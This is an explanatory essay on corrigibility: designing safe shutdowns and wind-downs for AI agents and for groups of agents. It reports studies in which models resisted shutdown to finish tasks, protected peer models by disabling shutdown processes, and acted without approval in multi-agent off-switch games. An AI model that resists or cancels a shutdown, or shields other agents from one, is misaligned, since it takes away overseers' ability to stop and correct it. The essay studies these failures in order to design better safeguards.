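The scheme also makes the strong assumptions that its designers will anticipate every dangerous ability, that abilities will grow without large jumps, and that people will stop building stronger systems once one has shut itself down.

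### Requiring that a shutdown do no harm

Carey and Everitt's own proposal deals most directly with the harm a stop can cause. They call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** if the human asks for a shutdown, the agent and any agents it has created shut down.
- **Vigilance:** the agent ensures that the human asks for a shutdown whenever continuing would be worse than stopping.
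- **Caution:** the expected value of shutting the agent down is never below zero, where zero is an outcome that leaves people neither better nor worse off.

Together, these conditions guarantee that people don't lose on average. The human lets the agent continue only when continuing is at least as good as stopping, and the agent obeys if the human stops it. So the result is at least as good as a shutdown, which the caution condition ensures is worth at least zero.

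Without the caution condition, an agent could avoid being shut down by making itself indispensable. Suppose faulty agents will do $800 of damage if they finish the billing migration, but halting them instantly would cost $1,000 in missed payments. A vigilant manager would let them finish and lose $800, even though the agents had not disobeyed or hidden anything. With a separate switch for each customer, halting would cost almost nothing, so the manager could stop the agents and avoid nearly all of the loss.

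Carey and Everitt's caution condition uses an average, so it can be met even if stopping is disastrous in rare cases. If stopping leaves people $10 better off in 99 cases out of 100 and $500 worse off in the other, the average is still a gain of $4.90. The rule for a stoppable state is stricter, because it requires a safe way to stop from every state that a step could lead to. The caution condition is also hard to check in practice, because doing so requires knowing how much people value each outcome.

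An older idea in AI safety is the abortable plan, which people can end at any point with little further effect on the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who described the idea on the reference site Arbital, gave the example of tiny self-copying machines with a quiet way to destroy themselves and every copy. Aborting a plan has to prevent whatever it leaves behind from causing more trouble, which is also what the 500 customers need. It doesn't have to undo what the plan has already done.

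Benavoli and colleagues assign this work to whatever surrounds the agent. They treat a shutdown command as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the task. Their example is an aircraft's autopilot, which people can switch off because a qualified pilot is there to take over. If no qualified person is available, other equipment has to bring the system into a fail-safe state. They conclude that designers "only need to ensure that the surrounding infrastructure can handle" the change.

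This division of labour is sensible, but "only" understates the work. An aircraft has a trained pilot, instruments that show its condition and controls that work without the autopilot. A billing migration has none of these unless somebody builds them. Until then, the value of a stop does depend on the task and how far it has progressed.

### Unfinished work as a reason to resist

Schlatter and colleagues found that some leading models resisted shutdown to finish a task. Thorstad notes that after the team told models to allow shutdown, Grok 4 accounted for most of the remaining resistance. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining to the models either how to shut down or why they were being asked to.

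Newer models resist less often, but they still give unfinished work as one of their reasons. In the main tests by Biyani and colleagues, another AI model categorized the reasons given in replies that didn't comply.

| Reason given for not stopping | Programming tasks | Command-line tasks | Developer sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task comes first | 12% | 22% | 26% |
| The work is nearly finished | 14% | 5% | 8% |
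| The request looks suspicious | 8% | 39% | 21% |
| No reason given | 52% | 24% | 9% |

The first two reasons together account for roughly a quarter to a third of the failures, or at most about 1 per cent of all requests. In one case, Kimi K3 confirmed that a request was genuine but still postponed the shutdown because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted".

On the programming tasks, models resisted more often near the end of the job. The rate rose from 0.3 per cent in the first tenth of the conversation to 1.2 per cent in the last. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, it rose from 1.6 to 6.1 per cent. The other two sets of tasks didn't show this pattern. On the command-line tasks, resistance was highest around the middle.

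Resistance was lowest in all three sets when the model was told that the team had cancelled the task and wouldn't use its changes. This information removes the point of finishing, so a stop order should probably include it when it's true.

A stated reason may not be the real cause of a model's behaviour. The tests also began only after a request had arrived, so they would not have detected an agent that persuaded its operator never to send one. The models were pursuing assigned tasks, and a model with a harmful goal of its own might resist more.

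### The dispute over wind-down

A wind-down protects customers from partial work, but it also gives an untrusted agent more time to act and can give it a reason to create unfinished work. Suppose the agent creating new schedules may keep running until every customer whose old schedule is gone has a new one. It gets 50 seconds if 500 customers are waiting, but five minutes if the agents let that number grow to 3,000.

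Supporters of an immediate halt can cite evidence that some models already carry on because a task is nearly finished. Permission to tidy up makes that behaviour harder to detect, since tidying up and stalling can look alike. The case for a wind-down is that an immediate halt doesn't remove the danger when the unfinished work is itself dangerous. Operators may also hesitate to order a halt if halting regularly harms customers.

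Much of the disagreement comes from treating "wind-down" as something the agent does for itself. There are at least three ways to arrange a wind-down. The table assumes that an agent takes 10 actions a second.

| Arrangement | What the agent can still do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed deadline of 60 seconds | up to 600 actions of any kind its access allows | 600 actions can do a lot of harm |
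| A short list of permitted actions | create 500 named schedules | the agent can still enter wrong amounts |
| A wind-down run by other software | nothing | somebody has to prepare it in advance |

A deadline limits how long the agent can act but not what it does in that time, so by itself it protects better against a slow agent than against a hostile one. It works well as a backstop, as in a category 1 stop.

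A list of permitted actions restricts the agent much more tightly, especially if the harness supplies the amounts and the agent only triggers each entry. In that case, however, ordinary software could do the same work. The list is most useful when the remaining steps need judgement, such as choosing a sensible point at which to stop editing a program.

If other software runs the wind-down, the agent has no part in the decision. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) makes a related case for a small, simple shutdown module whose code people could rigorously verify. The module should work even if the designers have made large errors elsewhere, and the agent should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore it.

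A program that repairs billing records can't be nearly as small or simple as one that only switches an agent off, so it makes sense to keep them apart. The small program withdraws the agent's access, and the larger one then repairs the records. If the repair fails, some customers still have no schedule, but the agent doesn't get its access back.

The third arrangement seems the best default for most jobs that change important records, with a deadline for the repair program too. An agent could have a short list of permitted actions when the stop has nothing to do with its behaviour, as with a budget limit. In either case, a cap on unfinished work, such as the limit of 300 customers, prevents agents from gaining time by leaving more undone.

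### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks them not to undermine people's ability to correct them or shut them down, although they may object openly. For long tasks, it advises particular caution before destructive actions, since that is when pausing to ask a person is most likely to be worth the delay. If a model notices that a process is still running without anyone's knowledge, the constitution encourages it to stop the work in an orderly way or get a person's attention.

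OpenAI's Model Spec bars its models from making it a goal to evade shutdown. The Spec also calls for an agreed scope when a model works largely on its own, covering which side effects are acceptable and when the work should end.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct, which THE Journal described in September 2026, puts human control above finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

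These rules would lead to somewhat different behaviour in the billing migration. Under Microsoft's draft, an agent that had lost permission to create schedules should leave the 500 customers as they were and report that the job had failed. Anthropic's idea of an orderly close could allow the agent to finish migrating those customers, but it applies to work that nobody is watching, and an explicit order to stop would override it. Under OpenAI's agreed scope, the company assigning the job could list the permitted wind-down actions in advance, though the harness would still have to enforce that list.

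## Corrigibility when several agents are involved

Most proposals for corrigible AI concern a single agent and the people in charge of it. A group of agents can resist being stopped even if each agent would accept it when working alone, because the other agents affect what each agent learns and what would be lost if it stopped.

### Agents that create other agents

An agent that obeys stop orders is little help if it has already created a sub-agent that ignores them. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which set out the original conditions for corrigibility, therefore extends them to any subsystem an agent creates. None of the designs examined in the paper met all the conditions.

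In Nayebi's design, each sub-agent receives exact copies of its parent's five ranked objectives and must pass them on to any sub-agents of its own. Nayebi proves an upper limit on the chance that, within a fixed number of rounds, an agent acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible. This limit is low if the system has learned the objectives accurately and plans well.

The proof's other conditions are very restrictive. Let *γ* be the weight the agent gives to the next round relative to the current one, and *M* the sum of each objective's highest possible weighted score in a round. The proof requires each safety margin, roughly the score the agent loses by breaking a safety rule, to exceed 2*Mγ* ÷ (1 − *γ*). But the margin for avoiding irreversible effects is always below *M* ÷ 4, because three other objectives have larger weights. Both can be true only if *γ* is less than 1/9,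 which makes the agent extremely short-sighted for a job with thousands of steps.

The limit also grows quickly with the number of rounds, because it includes the factor 1 + 1/*γ* + 1/*γ*² + …, with one term for each round. If *γ* is 0.1, this factor is 11 for two rounds and 11,111 for five, so even a five-round guarantee requires almost perfect learning.

Inheritance may fail too. An attacker could overwrite a sub-agent's objectives. Nayebi proves that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary altered agent will ever break the rules, though checking a limited number of steps is feasible. In the billing migration, the vendor's helper would inherit nothing because another company built it.

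A parent agent may also protect its sub-agent from a stop. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) found that all eight models tested sometimes protected another model, for example by disabling a shutdown process. A replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, found no significant difference when the colleague was a human employee facing dismissal, so the behaviour may not be specific to other AI systems.

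*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including some released this autumn. Some scenarios asked an agent to shut down a related one, such as its own sub-agent or another copy of the same model. In 70 per cent of the cases where agents resisted, they intervened directly, for instance by cancelling the shutdown. Harnesses should therefore pass a stop down the agent tree without relying on the parent's model.

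### Learning from another agent's interruptions

Orseau and Armstrong's method keeps interruptions from distorting what a single agent learns. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) show why that method is not enough for a group of agents.

In one example, two self-driving cars are on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. The cars learn by trial and error, earning rewards for speed and penalties for following too closely. Adam sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car therefore learns to stay close despite the penalty. Adam's brake still works, but he is now afraid to use it, even on snow. Shielding each car from the effects of its own interruptions wouldn't solve the problem, because nobody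 ever interrupted Bob's car.

Their definition of dynamic safe interruptibility has two requirements:

- The agents keep trying every action in every situation, even as interruptions become more frequent.
- Given the agents' current estimates, the situation and the action taken, what they learn next doesn't depend on how likely interruptions are.

Whether agents can meet the second requirement depends on what they observe. A joint-action learner observes every agent's actions and estimates the value of each combination of actions, while an independent learner observes only its own actions.

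El Mhamdi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a game for two agents, *a* and *b*. Each plays 0 or 1, and both earn 1 if they match and nothing otherwise. An interruption forces *a* to play 0 and *b* to play 1. Let *ε* be the chance that an agent explores by choosing at random, and *θ* the chance of an interruption.

Suppose *b* currently favours 1. It then plays 0 only if it is not interrupted and picks 0 while exploring. The probability of this, (*ε* ÷ 2) × (1 − *θ*), is also *a*'s chance of a reward for playing 0. If *ε* is 0.2, the chance is 10 per cent without interruptions, but 5 per cent if *θ* is 0.5. As an independent learner, *a* observes only that playing 0 is rewarded less often.

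Interruptions can even reverse which action looks better. The next table uses the same figures but supposes that *b* favours 0.

| | Average reward to *a* for playing 0 | Average reward to *a* for playing 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Interruptions half the time | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Interrupted rounds discarded | 0.90 | 0.10 |

A joint-action learner avoids this mistake. It learns that two 0s earn 1 and that a 0 and a 1 earn nothing, and interruptions change only how often it sees each combination. Independent learners can also meet the definition if they receive a signal whenever any agent is interrupted and they discard what happened in that round.

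A company that trains its billing agents on past migrations should therefore mark every run in which somebody stopped any agent. But the agents would then learn nothing about preparing for a stop, as with Orseau and Armstrong's method. The proofs also cover only agents that store their estimates in a table, whereas current AI agents use neural networks.

### When deferring depends on the other agents

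In the off-switch game, a single agent has a reason to let a human decide. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) extends the game to several agents with one human overseer. The agents choose simultaneously, and each can act without approval, wait for the human's decision or switch itself off. They are uncertain how much their actions are worth, and their estimates may differ, but each knows what the others believe. The human knows the true values but sometimes chooses badly.

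In this model, an agent is individually corrigible if, when every other agent is off, waiting is at least as good for it as its other options. A group is corrigible if it meets two conditions. First, all agents waiting must be a Nash equilibrium, meaning no agent would gain by changing only its own choice. Second, in every equilibrium where agents don't choose at random, waiting must be at least as good for each agent as acting or switching off.

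In the main example, two agents each control an advertising campaign for the same firm. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40 per cent of the budget and the second 60 per cent. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other campaign to lose 0.48. The table shows what each agent expects to gain.

| The other agent | Agent 1 acts | Agent 1 waits | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits |
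|---|---|---|---|---|
| is off | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| waits | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| acts | −0.10 | −0.18 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

Both agents are individually corrigible, since each would wait if the other were off. Agent 2 would also wait if Agent 1 did. But if Agent 2 waits, Agent 1 does better by acting, because waiting would let the human run only Agent 2's campaign, which Agent 1 expects to lose money. Once Agent 1 acts, Agent 2 does better by acting too, so both launch their campaigns without approval, even though by their own estimates both would have done better if both had waited.

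An earlier version of the paper gives a simpler example with two rival countries' cyber-defence agents. Each agent gets 6 if both wait and 3 if both act. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each agent should do whatever it expects the other to do, so they could settle on both waiting or both acting.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that individually corrigible agents form a corrigible group when their effects are additive, meaning that the value of both acting is the sum of their separate values. Otherwise, the group may not be corrigible. Whether an agent waits when another acts depends on what its own action would add. If its uncertainty about that contribution follows a bell curve, it waits when

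|*μ*| ≤ *σ*² ÷ 2*β*

where *μ* is the expected contribution, *σ* is the standard deviation and *β* measures how error-prone the human is. If *σ* and *β* are both 1, the limit is 0.5. An agent that expects its action to add 0.4 will wait, but if acting together brings a bonus of 0.15, its contribution rises to 0.55 and it acts.

One billing agent cancels the old schedule and the other creates a new one, and either action causes harm without the other. Because their effects are far from additive, testing each agent's willingness to defer separately reveals little about how the pair will behave.

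The result depends partly on human error. If the agents know the true values and the human never makes a mistake, waiting is always at least as good as the alternatives. But a more reliable human doesn't always make agents more willing to defer. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) reports cases in an earlier two-agent model where an agent accepted supervision more often as the human became less rational. This happened when the agents were unsure whether their interests conflicted.

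### Agents that stop at different times

In the multi-agent off-switch game, all agents switch off at once, and the payoff for doing so is always zero. But the billing agents may stop at different times, and the harm depends on how much time passes between their stops. This can give an otherwise obedient agent a reason to keep running. The following example is an inference from these models, not a published result.

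Suppose the creating agent obeys a stop order unless it expects obeying to cost more than $600. As in the earlier example, a missed payment costs $20, and a tenth of the stranded customers miss one before anyone repairs their schedules. The cancelling agent removes 10 schedules a second.

| Situation | Customers stranded if the creating agent stops now | Expected cost | Creating agent |
|---|---|---|---|
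| Tested alone | 0 | $0 | stops |
| Cancelling agent is 250 ahead and stops at the same time | 250 | $500 | stops |
| Cancelling agent is 250 ahead and stops 10 seconds later | 350 | $700 | continues |
| Same delay, with a shared stopping plan | 0 | about $0 | stops |

The creating agent's goals stay the same throughout, but a delay in stopping the cancelling agent is enough to make the creating agent disobey. The cancelling agent would also pass a test on its own, since stopping it never leaves another customer without a schedule.

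Under the shared plan, the company decides before the job starts in what order the agents will stop, and assigns the missing schedules to the recovery program. The harness sends the plan to the agents and repeats it in the stop command. The harm from stopping the creating agent no longer depends on how far ahead the cancelling agent is, so the creating agent has no task-based reason to continue.

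*SurvAIval* provides some evidence for both parts of this argument. A coding agent told to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10 per cent of runs, and in 54 per cent when the memory also contained the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Some reluctance was reasonable, and saving the notes elsewhere first would have removed the reason for it.

In other scenarios, Zhang and colleagues made the work less likely to fail without the agent. The share of all runs in which agents resisted and cited the task fell from about 12 per cent to about 6 per cent. These tests used simulated tools and didn't involve two agents stopping at different times, so they support the mechanism more than the billing example.

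The plan helps only if the agents expect it to work. If the recovery program failed during the last stop, the creating agent has a good reason to doubt it. The plan also won't keep an agent from resisting for other reasons, so the harness still has to enforce the stop.

### Who notices that the group should stop

Agents that would all accept being stopped may still keep doing harm if none of them notices the problem. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, each with a manager and eight programmers running on the same Claude model.

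One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for those written by single agents. The difference was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and about 5 points or less with two less capable models.

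The ranking was different on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, where Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A team's behaviour on one task is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour on another.

An AI model read the transcripts to find out what had gone wrong. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished sepsis program, notice the harm or try to fix it. On average, an agent noticed the harm in about 27 per cent of the ordinary teams' runs on the sepsis task and 7 per cent on the news task. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the single agents' advantage on the sepsis task, but much less on the news task.

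Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 points on average. Adding a written safety specification increased the gain to 32 points. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help, nor did a group chat or having agents review one another's work. On the news task, the lead alone made almost no difference, but the lead and the specification together improved the safety score by 8.5 points.

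The experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues provides evidence about noticing that something is wrong, the step before stopping, but it didn't test stopping itself. The lead's job was to repair the program, so the experiment doesn't show whether a lead would halt the team or whether the other agents would obey. It still suggests that giving every agent permission to call a stop may not be enough, much as it wasn't enough at Davis station that everyone could have pressed the escalator button.

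In the billing migration, the company should therefore make one agent or program responsible for checking the combined result. An ordinary program is better for comparing the agents' counts, because it can do this every second and won't skip a check on the grounds that another agent has already done it. A lead agent would be more useful for problems nobody anticipated, such as customers with two accounts. It should be able to start the planned wind-down, but not to restart the group or block a stop.
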